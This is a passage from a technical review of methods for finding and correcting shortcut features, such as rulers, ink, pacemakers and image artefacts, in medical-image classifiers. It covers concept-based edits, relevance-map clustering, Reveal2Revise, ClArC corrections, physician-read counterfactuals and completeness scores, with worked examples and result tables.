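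A separate concept detector showed that these edits often changed more than one feature. Raising the pigmentation number increased the detector's output for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its output for a blue-whitish veil by 7.2. If the melanoma score then rises, the veil may be responsible. Rahman and colleagues therefore attribute each effect to the whole edit, not to a single concept.

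They also tested whether the method could identify what a classifier uses, by training control classifiers to recognise one known concept each. The method failed at first because one control was faulty. This control was trained to recognise the blue-whitish veil, but it responded much more to the edits for blood vessels and pigmentation than to those for the veil. It had probably learned the wrong feature, because veils were so rare that its two groups of training images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, compared with 1.22 in the label for blood vessels.

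The researchers then built 16 new controls from pairs of images that differed mainly in the intended concept. The edits identified the right concept in all 16, as did a purely association-based method that predicted the classifier's output from concept scores. The researchers' version of TCAV identified it in 11. The association-based method may do less well on ordinary classifiers, because pairing the images removed most of the correlation between concepts that usually misleads such methods.

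Statistical significance was not enough to separate real effects from false ones. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, which should have taught them nothing about melanoma, but some still responded significantly to the edits. The size of the response was more useful. The pigmentation edit raised the raw melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on unshuffled ISIC 2020 diagnoses, by 3.12 on average, which would take a melanoma probability from 10% to about 72%. After adjusting for the scale of each classifier's scores, the response was about four times that of the classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses.

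### When only the outputs are available

VCR needs gradients, so unlike comparing errors, it can't be used on a model that a hospital can reach only through a company's interface. Comparing errors also starts from the patients the model misclassified, whereas a list of sensitivities may include many features that affect the output without causing harm.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, show how far this approach can go for chest X-rays. Their program groups images using the picture, the radiologist's report and technical data about the scan, together with the true diagnosis and the classifier's answer. Within a group that has many errors, it looks for words that are more common in the reports of misread patients than in those of correctly read patients with the same diagnosis:

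$$\text{distinctiveness}(t) = \mu_{\text{err}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average weight of word *t* in each set of reports. The weight is higher when a report uses the word often and lower when most reports contain it.

To test the program, Liu and colleagues trained networks with known faults. In one experiment, tubes and other devices were associated with X-rays that showed no collapsed lung, so the network tended to miss a collapse when a device was present. The program's top words for the errors included "tube" and "line". Of the ten images it placed most firmly in the error group, 57% contained a device when it used the pictures alone and 64% when it also used the technical data, compared with 47% of all misread images.

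These percentages are somewhat optimistic because the program formed up to five groups and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted fault. An analyst looking for an unknown fault could not choose a group this way. Another experiment showed the usual weakness of association, which is that a word can be linked to errors without naming their cause. The researchers had mislabelled some frontal X-rays during training, but the most distinctive word in the errors was "portable". Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so the word was a useful clue, but replacing the machines would not have fixed the errors.

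An analyst without access to the network's internals can still test such a clue by editing images, because the test requires only the classifier's outputs. She would make two copies of each of 200 mole images, one with ink added and one with skin-coloured dots, and compare the outputs. If the ink changes the outputs, the manufacturer has a reason to retrain the classifier. If it does not, she should find out what else the misread inked lesions have in common.

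## Finding faults nobody named, and correcting them

*Mask of Truth* points out that methods for detecting and correcting shortcuts often examine one type of bias and need someone to know about it beforehand. An expert can instead look for unknown faults by computing an explanation for every image, grouping similar explanations, and examining the unusual groups. If the explanations for 30 out of 1,000 melanomas all highlight the edge of the picture, the expert can check those 30 images for rulers.

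### Grouping relevance maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups heatmaps. The heatmaps usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the classifier's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. In the simplest version, neuron *i* receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron *j* in the next layer, and *R* is relevance. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.6 received inputs of 2 and 1 from two neurons below it, they get 0.4 and 0.2. The total stays the same, so each pixel ends up with a share of the output.

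The rest of SpRAy works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every image of one diagnosis. With several diagnoses mixed together, the groups might simply correspond to the diagnoses.
2. Shrink the maps and measure how much each pair differs.
3. Link each map to its nearest neighbours, and divide the resulting network where it has few links. This is spectral clustering.
4. Plot the maps in two dimensions and open the images in each group.

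Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, review SpRAy and related methods and test them on medical data. They note that SpRAy once revealed that a classifier of everyday photographs recognised horses by photographers' watermarks. SpRAy works best when the artefact usually appears in the same place. In their melanoma classifier, the maps for images with a black circle around the lesion formed a clear group, but those for images with rulers were scattered across the plot.

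The remedy is to group images by the relevance of the network's internal features instead of the relevance of individual pixels. Each feature is a small grid of values that a convolutional layer produces. A feature that responds to ruler markings will be relevant wherever the ruler lies in the image. Pahde and colleagues kept only the highest relevance in each grid, leaving one number per feature, and the images with rulers then formed a separate group.

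### Splitting relevance among internal features

An ordinary heatmap combines everything that affected the output. Concept relevance propagation produces a separate map for each feature. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one feature, sets the others to zero, and continues the calculation down to the pixels. Suppose a melanoma output of 0.9 divides into 0.5 for one feature, 0.3 for another and 0.1 for all the rest. The first feature's map might cover the irregular border of the mole, and the second's might cover a ruler.

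Someone still has to work out what each feature represents. The method selects the images in which the feature had the highest relevance, rather than the highest activation, because a feature can respond strongly to hair without affecting the diagnosis.

The analyst can also look for unusual features directly by making a table of relevance scores, with a row for each image and a column for each feature, and comparing the columns. Features that the classifier uses in similar ways have similar columns, so a feature with an unusual column is worth inspecting. In the melanoma classifier, this search found features that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. Pahde and colleagues found the same ruler features when they examined benign keratosis, a harmless growth.

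Looking for outliers can fail when a shortcut is common. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the heart recordings for one disease, and the affected recordings formed a group so large that it looked normal. A related method, prototypical concept-based explanations, found the noise by dividing each diagnosis into typical patterns of feature relevance. One pattern covered 50% of the test recordings, the same share that had added noise.

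This method did not isolate chest X-rays with pacemakers, because a feature that responded to pacemakers was relevant in nearly every pattern. Grouping the images made these X-rays easy to find. Artificially brightened X-rays also formed a clear group, but nobody could have recognised the problem from the features, because the features' example images did not look noticeably bright. An analyst therefore has to try several searches.

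Pahde and colleagues say their searches detected every artefact they considered. But like Sauter and colleagues, they knew what to look for. An analyst without that knowledge might have to examine many harmless groups first.

### From a few suspicious images to a labelled artefact

Reveal2Revise is a procedure that connects the search to a correction. Pahde and colleagues extended it with steps for labelling the artefact:

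1. Find outlying images or features, and have an expert decide whether they reflect an artefact.
2. Fit a CAV to the artefact, with the suspicious images as examples.
3. Rank the other images by their projection on the CAV, which is the presence score.
4. Inspect the highest-scoring images that still count as clean, correct their labels and refit the CAV. Repeat until the labels stop changing.
5. Locate the artefact within the images.
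6. Correct the classifier.
7. Evaluate it again, and return to the first step if necessary.

The researchers tested the procedure on heart recordings and three image collections. Each image collection already contained artefacts, and they inserted one more to create a fault they could control.

| Collection | Images | Task | Existing artefacts | Inserted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 25,331 | Eight types of skin lesion | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle in 20% of melanomas |
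| HyperKvasir | 10,662 | Disease or no disease in the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert (part) | 28,878 | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |

Many of the existing artefacts were linked to a diagnosis. The labelled band-aids appeared only with naevi, the insertion tubes were mostly in images without disease, and the pacemakers were mostly in patients with enlarged hearts.

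Pahde and colleagues evaluated the ranking by average precision, which is higher when images containing the artefact are nearer the top of the list and reaches 1.00 when they all come before any clean image. In one layer of ResNet50, a common convolutional network, average precision was 1.00 for band-aids, 0.92 for rulers and 0.83 for pacemakers. Results varied greatly between layers. In VGG16, an older network, average precision for pacemakers was 0.16 in an early layer and 0.87 in a later one. CAVs usually did better than the best single feature, but one feature in ResNet50's last block reached an average precision of 0.95 for pacemakers, higher than any CAV for that artefact.

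Some apparent mistakes were labelling errors, where one of the highest-scoring images had no ruler or pacemaker label but did contain the artefact. Correcting such labels should improve the next CAV.

The loop can still miss one variety of the artefact. If all the first examples show a ruler along the bottom edge, the highest-scoring images may show the same thing, and the labels may stop changing before anyone sees a ruler on the left. The analyst can check by inspecting a random sample of low-scoring images. If she finds 4 rulers in a sample of 200, and there are 20,000 low-scoring images, she has probably missed about 400 rulers.

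To locate the artefact, she multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the CAV and propagates the products back to the pixels to make a map. The products add up to the presence score, so the map shows which parts of the image account for that score. For the timestamp, up to 74% of the relevance fell inside the true area. For the black circle, the best overlap between the map and the true area was only 16%, because the networks responded to the circle's edge rather than the black region around it.

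### Correcting the classifier

The most obvious correction is to remove or edit the affected images and train the classifier again. This requires the whole training set, takes a lot of computing and may discard useful images. Pahde and colleagues therefore compared cheaper methods, some of which continue training with an added penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

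A pixel penalty, called right for the right reasons (RRR), is high when the output depends on pixels inside the artefact:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \big(m \cdot \nabla_x \log f(x)\big)^2$$

where *m* is 1 inside the artefact and 0 elsewhere. This needs a mask for every affected image. It also can't handle extra brightness, which has no particular location.

A sensitivity penalty (RR-ClArC) works on the activations, so it requires only a label for each image to fit the CAV:

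$$\text{penalty} = \big(v_C \cdot \nabla h(a)\big)^2$$

This is the square of the concept sensitivity, and training pushes it towards zero.

Projection (P-ClArC) requires no further training. Each time the classifier receives an image, a program changes the activation so that the artefact's presence score equals the average for clean images, $\bar{s}$:

$$a' = a - (v_C \cdot a - \bar{s})\,v_C$$

A selective version (rP-ClArC) applies the projection only under certain conditions, such as when the CAV detects the artefact. Pahde and colleagues recommend pattern-based CAVs for both the penalty and the projection.

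They tested each corrected network on clean images and on copies with the artefact added to every image, whatever the diagnosis. The uncorrected ResNet50 classified 87% of the clean skin images correctly but only 28% of those with the black circle. It labelled 2% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma without the circle and 85% with it. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artefact.

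| Version | Skin lesions, black circle | Digestive tract, timestamp | Chest X-rays, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| Pixel penalty | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | not tested |
| Sensitivity penalty | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| Projection | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Selective projection | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

The sensitivity penalty was clearly the best method for ResNet50, but not for VGG16. There, the pixel penalty raised accuracy on images with the black circle from 25% to 73%, while the sensitivity penalty raised it to 64%. The pixel penalty did as well with automatically computed masks as with exact ones, even though the computed masks covered only the circle's edge.

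The re-evaluation needs more than a concept score. In a vision transformer, the sensitivity penalty reduced average sensitivity to the black circle from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. Because the penalty trains the network to lower this sensitivity, a low value is not independent evidence that the fault was corrected. The network probably still detected the circle through other directions in its activations.

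All of these accuracy figures are for artefacts that the researchers inserted. The researchers do not report accuracy before and after correcting for band-aids, rulers or pacemakers. Real rulers vary in colour, position and markings, so one CAV may capture them less completely than it captures the same black circle in every image.

The penalties also need some tuning. If $\lambda$ is too small, the classifier keeps using the artefact, and if it is too large, training damages other features. The best value for the sensitivity penalty ranged from 10 to $5 \times 10^{12}$, depending on the network and the collection.

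### How a correction can damage valid features

Removing an artefact's CAV also removes part of any valid concept that points in a similar direction. Suppose the CAV for rulers is (0.6, 0.8), the direction for an irregular pigment network is (1, 0), and clean images have an average ruler score of zero. A mole with an irregular network and no ruler has the activation (1, 0). Its ruler score is 0.6, so the projection changes the activation to (0.64, −0.48). The presence score for the irregular network falls from 1 to 0.64.

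If both directions have length 1, the share of the valid concept that the projection removes is the square of their cosine similarity:

$$\text{share lost} = (v_{\text{artefact}} \cdot v_{\text{valid}})^2$$

A similarity of 0.2 costs only 4% of the valid concept, while a similarity of 0.8 costs 64%.

The damage in the experiments was sometimes severe. Projection lowered VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. Pahde and colleagues call this kind of harm "collateral damage".

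Selective projection kept VGG16's accuracy on clean images at 84%, because it changes few of them. On images with the black circle, accuracy was only 59%, about the same as with ordinary projection. The classifier is therefore still much less accurate for patients whose images contain the artefact, who would all have heart disease if the artefact were a pacemaker.

Besides entanglement, accuracy may stay low because a classifier that relied on a shortcut never learned enough about the clinical signs. Projection does not let it learn them, but further training does, which may explain why the sensitivity penalty worked better in ResNet50.

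Pahde and colleagues warn that colours typical of certain lesions may be entangled with skin tone. Making a classifier ignore skin tone could then weaken its response to a diagnostic colour. The analyst should therefore compare the classifier's sensitivity to clinical concepts, and its accuracy for each patient group, before and after the correction.

### Correcting a skin-cancer model through its concepts

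An earlier method lets the user choose which concepts the classifier should ignore. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, start with a modified form of SpRAy. They attach each heatmap to a small copy of its image, so that the groups depend on both the image's appearance and the regions the classifier relied on. They also apply a Fourier transform, which describes the heatmaps by their repeating patterns and helps separate similar groups. A person then names each group and discards those with no clear meaning.

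In ISIC2019 and ISIC2020, the groups included dark corners, dark borders, rulers, dense hair and air pockets (bubbles under the lens). Dark corners were much more common in melanomas than in benign images. To show how serious the problem can be, Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier reached an AUC of 0.73 on skin images with the lesions completely covered.

They fit a CAV for each artefact and for clinical concepts from derm7pt or SkinCon, then use the CAVs to convert each activation into a list of concept scores. A new final layer makes the diagnosis from these scores alone, using logical rules. The user marks the concepts it should ignore, and training adds a penalty:

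$$\text{penalty} = \sum_d \left(H_d\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial s_d}\right)^2$$

Here $s_d$ is the score for concept *d*, $\hat{y}$ is the output, and $H_d$ is 1 for concepts to ignore and 0 for the rest. A single mark on "dark corners" can apply to every image, whereas a pixel penalty needs a mask for each image.

Yan and colleagues built ConfDerm to test the correction on images without the same shortcuts. It contains 3,576 real skin images in five parts, each with a different artefact tied to one diagnosis. In one part, every benign training image has a dark border and no benign test image does. They report that the correction removed the artefacts' influence, made the model rely more on clinical concepts and improved its performance.

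Marking concepts cannot correct a CAV that mixes two concepts. If the CAV for irregular streaks also captures dark corners, the final layer could ignore the dark-corner score and still use the artefact through the streak score. Replacing the final layer also creates a new classifier, whose rules do not explain the original classifier's decisions.

### Asking physicians what changed

Heatmaps show where the evidence is, but when a heatmap covers a whole mole, the analyst can't tell from it whether the classifier used the mole's colour, texture or border. Counterfactual images can show which of these mattered. A generative model alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a doctor describes the difference.

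DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this to five dermatology classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are consumer smartphone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and the fifth classifier imitates the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. The researchers tested them on magnified images from ISIC and ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k.

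DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generative models, one for each combination of classifier and image type. Each model made two new images from every original, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Comparing these with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because any change that the generative model makes to every image will appear in both. They also modified an existing technique so that the generative models learned to avoid changes that did not affect the classifier's output.

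Image pairs were discarded if they had visible defects or if either image fell on the wrong side of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists then examined the remaining pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which image was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and recorded every feature that differed.

Finally, the researchers counted the answers for each classifier. They assigned a direction to a feature if it was stronger in one kind of image at least twice as often as in the other. For example, if the dermatologists looked at 200 pairs and noted redder skin in the malignant image in 45 and in the benign image in 15, redness would count as a malignant feature. If the counts were 35 and 25, it would have no clear direction.

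Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for all five classifiers and both types of image, and the dermatologists noted it in more than half of the pairs. It usually made a melanoma diagnosis more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on magnified images, a type it had never trained on. On magnified images, DeepDerm and both smartphone apps also responded to atypical pigment networks, another recognised sign of melanoma.

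The audit also found that classifiers relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the image's colour balance. DeGrave and colleagues call these features potentially undesirable and say nobody had reported them before. Colour balance can depend on the camera and the lighting, so it is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. Skin texture is harder to judge, because sun damage can change the skin's appearance and also raises the risk of melanoma.

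The counts do not measure how strongly each feature affects the output. As DeGrave and colleagues explain, the counts also depend on how many images a feature could apply to, which changes the generative model tends to make, and how easily a dermatologist can see those changes. A slight shift in colour could greatly affect the diagnosis but go unnoticed in most pairs.

Newer generative models can make more convincing pictures. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a diffusion model that turned healthy retinal images into diseased ones by adding lesions while preserving the patient's blood vessels, and experts found the results realistic. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models to explain pathology classifiers. But a realistic picture may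 not explain the classifier correctly. If the generative model cannot produce a particular artefact, the dermatologists will never see it change, even if the classifier depends on it.

### When a classifier has several shortcuts

A classifier may use different shortcuts for different patients. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) argue that a single map for the whole dataset can hide these differences. They compare three networks: the classifier under audit, a network that predicts a known attribute such as a patient's sex, and a reference network trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced for that attribute.

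For each image, they divide the picture into a grid and rank the squares by their importance to each network. They then calculate

$$\text{shortcut alignment} = \operatorname{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\big)$$

where *u*, *v* and *w* are the rankings for the audited, attribute and reference networks. The term $r_{u|w}$ is the part of *u* that *w* cannot predict with a straight line, and $r_{v|w}$ is the same for *v*. A high result means that the audited classifier and the attribute network have something in common that the diagnosis alone does not explain.

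Each square's contribution to this correlation is plotted to give a shortcut map for the image. A second calculation, with the attribute and reference networks swapped, maps the evidence for the diagnosis. Achara and colleagues group the images by both maps and call the results shortcut groups. The maps need careful reading because a square can also have a high value when it was less important to both networks than expected.

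Three of the five collections were medical (CheXpert, Camelyon17 and ISIC2019). The other two were CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, and Waterbirds, which has birds on different backgrounds. Across the collections, the groups differed in their maps and error rates, and a risk score based on them picked out sets of images that contained a large share of the classifier's errors. Weakening the features in the shortcut regions while strengthening those in the diagnostic regions generally reduced performance differences between groups of people or images.

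This method finds where a shortcut is and which images it affects, but only for an attribute that someone has already named and labelled. It could find image regions linked to patients' sex, for example, but it would not search for rulers unless the analyst trained a network to predict them.

*Peel, Don't Whack* examines what happens when someone corrects only some of a classifier's shortcuts. In its simplified linear model, the classifier adds the strength of the genuine signs and of every shortcut that points to the right diagnosis, then subtracts the strength of every shortcut that points to the wrong one. The diagnosis is correct if the total is above zero.

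Suppose the genuine signs have a strength of 1.5, rulers 2 and ink 1. For a melanoma where the ink points to the right diagnosis and the ruler to the wrong one, the total is 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, so the classifier is correct. If the analyst removes only the classifier's reliance on ink, the total becomes −0.5 and the classifier misses the melanoma. Removing its reliance on rulers instead would make it correct in every case, because the genuine signs would always outweigh the ink.

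In this model, correcting another shortcut never reduces accuracy for the worst-off group, but it can reduce accuracy for others. It is best to correct the strongest shortcut first. After each correction, the analyst should check the results for every combination of known artefacts, because the new errors could be missed in overall accuracy.

*Peel, Don't Whack* also describes a procedure that looks for shortcuts in the classifier's mistakes. One program captions difficult images and images that the classifier recognised easily. A language model turns the differences between the two sets of captions into hypotheses. An image editor then adds or removes each suspected feature, and another program checks that the edit did not change the true label. The classifier then trains on edited images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

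With automatically generated edits, the procedure improved on ordinary training in five of six tests but worked less well than with exact edits. The experiments used everyday photographs, including birds, cars, cats and dogs. Edits to medical images would be harder to check, because a program that removes ink might also smooth the irregular border of a melanoma. In a simulation with noise-free data, one such faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero once the classifier had fitted it. Regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting every example exactly, made the classifier less sensitive to the faulty edit.

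### What people still have to do

None of these methods is fully automatic, and they differ in the amount of expert time they need.

| Method | Work for people | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy and feature grouping | Open the images in each group and judge what they have in common | Access to the network's internals |
| Reveal2Revise | Confirm the artefact, inspect the ranked images and decide what to remove | A CAV, and usually further training |
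| Yan and colleagues' method | Name the groups, collect 20–70 examples per concept and mark the concepts to ignore | Expert labels for clinical concepts |
| Physician-named counterfactuals | Two dermatologists describe thousands of image pairs | A generative model for each classifier and type of image |
| Shortcut groups | Label the suspected attribute and inspect the groups | Two additional networks |
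| The *Peel, Don't Whack* procedure | Check a random sample of the accepted edits | Captioning, editing and checking programs |

The ranking in Reveal2Revise could save a lot of time. At five seconds per image, someone would need about 35 hours to look through all of ISIC2019 for rulers, but 42 minutes to inspect the 500 highest-scoring images. An analyst would usually repeat the inspection several times, though, and Pahde and colleagues did not measure the time saved. Describing pairs of counterfactuals takes much longer. At one minute per pair, two dermatologists who each described 2,000 pairs would need about 67 hours between them.

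Deciding whether the classifier should ignore a feature may require a specialist. The bluish tint that the melanoma classifier responds to could come from a camera or from a blue-whitish veil. Removing the feature would help if the camera causes the tint, but would lead to missed cancers if the veil does. A dermatologist could check the images in which the feature was most relevant to see whether the blue colour stops at the edge of the lesion or also covers the surrounding skin.

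## What a dataset-wide summary can miss

A dataset-wide summary can miss a shortcut that the classifier relies on, even if every number is correct, every CAV is reliable, and no opposite effects cancel out in the averages. The shortcut may be missing from the analyst's list of concepts, too rare to move an average, invisible to people, or absent from every image in the probe set.

### Features missing from the list

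*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know it exists. The researchers trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to recognise dog breeds. The images were real, but the researchers added an artificial hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty.

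To confirm that a network had learned the artefact, they took clean images that it had not assigned to that class, added the artefact and counted how many changed:

$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{images the network moves into the class once they have the artefact}}{\text{all the images tested}}$$

The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one artefact, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. They compared three kinds of explanation from the two groups of networks: heatmaps, TCAV scores, and lists of the training images that had most influenced an output.

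For the hand X-rays, a radiologist labelled six clinical concepts: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. When Adebayo and colleagues added the artefact to this list, the TCAV scores showed when a network relied on the tag or the stripes, but not when it relied on the blur. When they left the artefact out, the scores for the clinical concepts did not differ significantly between the faulty and sound networks, so an analyst who tested only those concepts would have had no warning. TCAV did at least avoid false alarms, whereas the heatmaps often highlighted a tag that the network ignored.

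Automatic discovery with ACE did not solve the problem. Its first step, which cuts images into patches, isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible artefacts. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

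| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not work when the user does not know about the artefact, but the medians support this less clearly. Among participants with TCAV scores, the faulty network's median rating was one point lower than the sound network's, with or without a warning. The warning may therefore have made people more suspicious of both networks rather than better at telling them apart.

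The comparison of heatmaps is also hard to interpret. On hand X-rays without the tag, heatmaps from faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, on a scale where identical images score 1. This is weak similarity by the researchers' guideline. However, two sound networks might also produce dissimilar heatmaps, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the fault caused the low scores.

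### The reply to Adebayo and colleagues

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise these measures as hard to interpret and impossible to compare between kinds of explanation. In their artificial test, heatmaps that identified the fault perfectly scored 0.991 on a similarity measure, and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the same measure.

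The researchers replaced the human reader with a second classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict whether a network relied on the artefact, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 50%.

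The images were computer-generated shapes, and the artefact was a small square, a stripe or random noise. Accuracy was 72–100% with heatmaps, 68–89% with lists of influential training images, and 57–74% with concept extraction, which predicts concepts from the network's activations. Concept extraction had the lowest accuracy of the three in five of the six tests. On images without the artefact, its accuracy was 53–65%.

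These results show that explanations can contain traces of an unlisted fault, which Adebayo and colleagues' measures could not establish, but not that an analyst could find the fault. The second classifier had learned from 140 networks, half of which had the artefact it had to detect, while an analyst usually has one network and no examples of its fault. She could build a similar detector by training many networks with planted ink or rulers, but she would first have to think of those artefacts. Cardozo and colleagues themselves say that people often cannot perceive the information. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest about whether an analyst could find such a fault.

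A newer method handles one visible artefact better. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a program that generates concept names from the images. On 29,967 skin images from ISIC, where coloured patches tend to appear beside benign lesions, it produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without prior information about the patches. The researchers used these concepts to find and remove affected training images, with a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%, and then retrained the final part of the classifier.

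The correction was only partly successful. Before the correction, adding a patch to malignant images that the classifier had recognised made it miss 74.9% of them. Afterwards, it still missed 59.9%. This may be partly because the filter overlooked some affected images. The researchers also used patch labels to choose which concepts to filter on, so the experiment does not show that someone without those labels would have picked the right ones from the full list.

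### How much of the output the concepts recover

An analyst can't list every possible feature, but she can measure whether her list is enough to reproduce the classifier's decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call this completeness. The main part of their score is

$$\max_g \Pr\Big[\,y = \arg\max_k\, h_k\big(g(c(x))\big)\Big]$$

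Here *c(x)* is the list of concept scores for image *x*, and *g* is a function that estimates the activation from those scores. The classifier's later layers, *h*, turn this estimate into an output for each diagnosis *k*, and *y* is the correct diagnosis. The formula gives the accuracy that remains when the classifier has only the concept scores to work from and *g* is the best possible.

Yeh and colleagues then rescale the result so that guessing scores 0 and the full classifier scores 1. For example, if accuracy is 90% with the full classifier, 50% with guessing and 82% with the concepts alone, completeness is (82 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.8. ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, uses Shapley values to divide this score among the concepts.

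For an audit, it is more useful to ask how well the concepts recover the classifier's own answers, right or wrong. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a simple formula for one concept that is either present (*c* = 1) or absent (*c* = −1), and a classifier whose answer *h(x)* is 1 or −1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = 1,-1} \big|\,\text{average } h(x) \text{ when } c = \ell\,\big| \cdot \Pr(c = \ell)$$

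Suppose 200 of 1,000 moles have a veil, and the classifier labels 180 of them as melanoma. It also labels 80 of the 800 moles without a veil as melanoma. If melanoma counts as 1 and any other answer as −1, the average answers are 0.8 with a veil and −0.8 without, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.9. Knowing only whether a mole has a veil, we can correctly predict the classifier's answer for 900 of the 1,000 moles.

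A low score is a clear sign that something is missing from the list. A high score is much less informative, because the classifier may be using a different feature that occurs alongside the listed one. If every mole with a veil in the probe set has ink beside it, and no other mole does, a classifier that responds only to ink will get a perfect score for "veil". Even a score of 0.99 leaves ten of 1,000 decisions unexplained, and those could be the patients whose diagnosis depended on a rare shortcut.

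Adding concepts can raise the score without improving the explanation. If a layer produces 1,000 numbers per image, *g* can rebuild the activation exactly from 1,000 CAVs with independent directions, whatever the CAVs are called. Concept scores can also carry information that has little to do with the concepts' names, as ConceptCLIP's did for blood cells.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a layer's activations. It divides their variation into a share for each listed concept, a share for the diagnosis, and an unexplained share. Where two concepts overlap, the stronger one gets the shared part. A large unexplained share may mean that the list is missing a shortcut, or that the network represents the listed concepts in a way that a linear method cannot capture.

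In one study, researchers trained networks on ISIC2019 after adding a microscope-lens artefact to between 0% and 90% of the melanomas. At the output, the artefact's share of the total for all listed concepts and diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43%. For a network trained without the artefact, that share was below 1% in the last two layers, even when the artefact was strongly correlated with melanoma in the audit images. An ordinary linear probe gave the artefact a share of up to 12%.

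This is good evidence that the method avoids false alarms, but the lens was on the list, and an unlisted shortcut could be harder to notice. A shortcut is tied to the diagnosis in the training data. If it is also tied to the diagnosis in the audit images, the method may count its variation under the diagnosis, and the unexplained share would stay small. Rane and colleagues intend the diagnosis to stand in for genuine signs of disease that nobody listed, but it can just as easily stand in for an unlisted shortcut such as ink.

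### Rare features

Averaging can hide even a listed feature that has a large effect in a few images. Suppose ink raises the raw melanoma score by 1.0 in 10 of 1,000 images and has no effect in the rest. The mean contribution of ink is then 10 × 1.0 / 1,000 = 0.01. Yet in one of those 10 images, ink would raise a melanoma probability of 50% to 73%.

The mean may not differ reliably from zero. If measurement error gives the contributions a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean over 1,000 images is about 0.01, which is about as large as the mean itself. Sorting the images by contribution is a far better way to find the ink. If the errors follow a bell curve, about seven of the ten highest contributions will come from inked images, and anyone who opens those ten will see the ink.

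Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, propose a table that keeps some of this detail. For each image, a segmentation program outlines named regions, such as "eyes" or "watermark", and a saliency method scores every pixel. The table, called a Segment Attribution Table, then lists each region's average score:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{\text{pixels}} M_i \cdot A$$

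where *A* is the saliency map, $M_i$ is 1 inside region *i* and 0 elsewhere, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the region. Because the regions have names, a watermark counts as the same feature in any corner of the picture, unlike in SpRAy.

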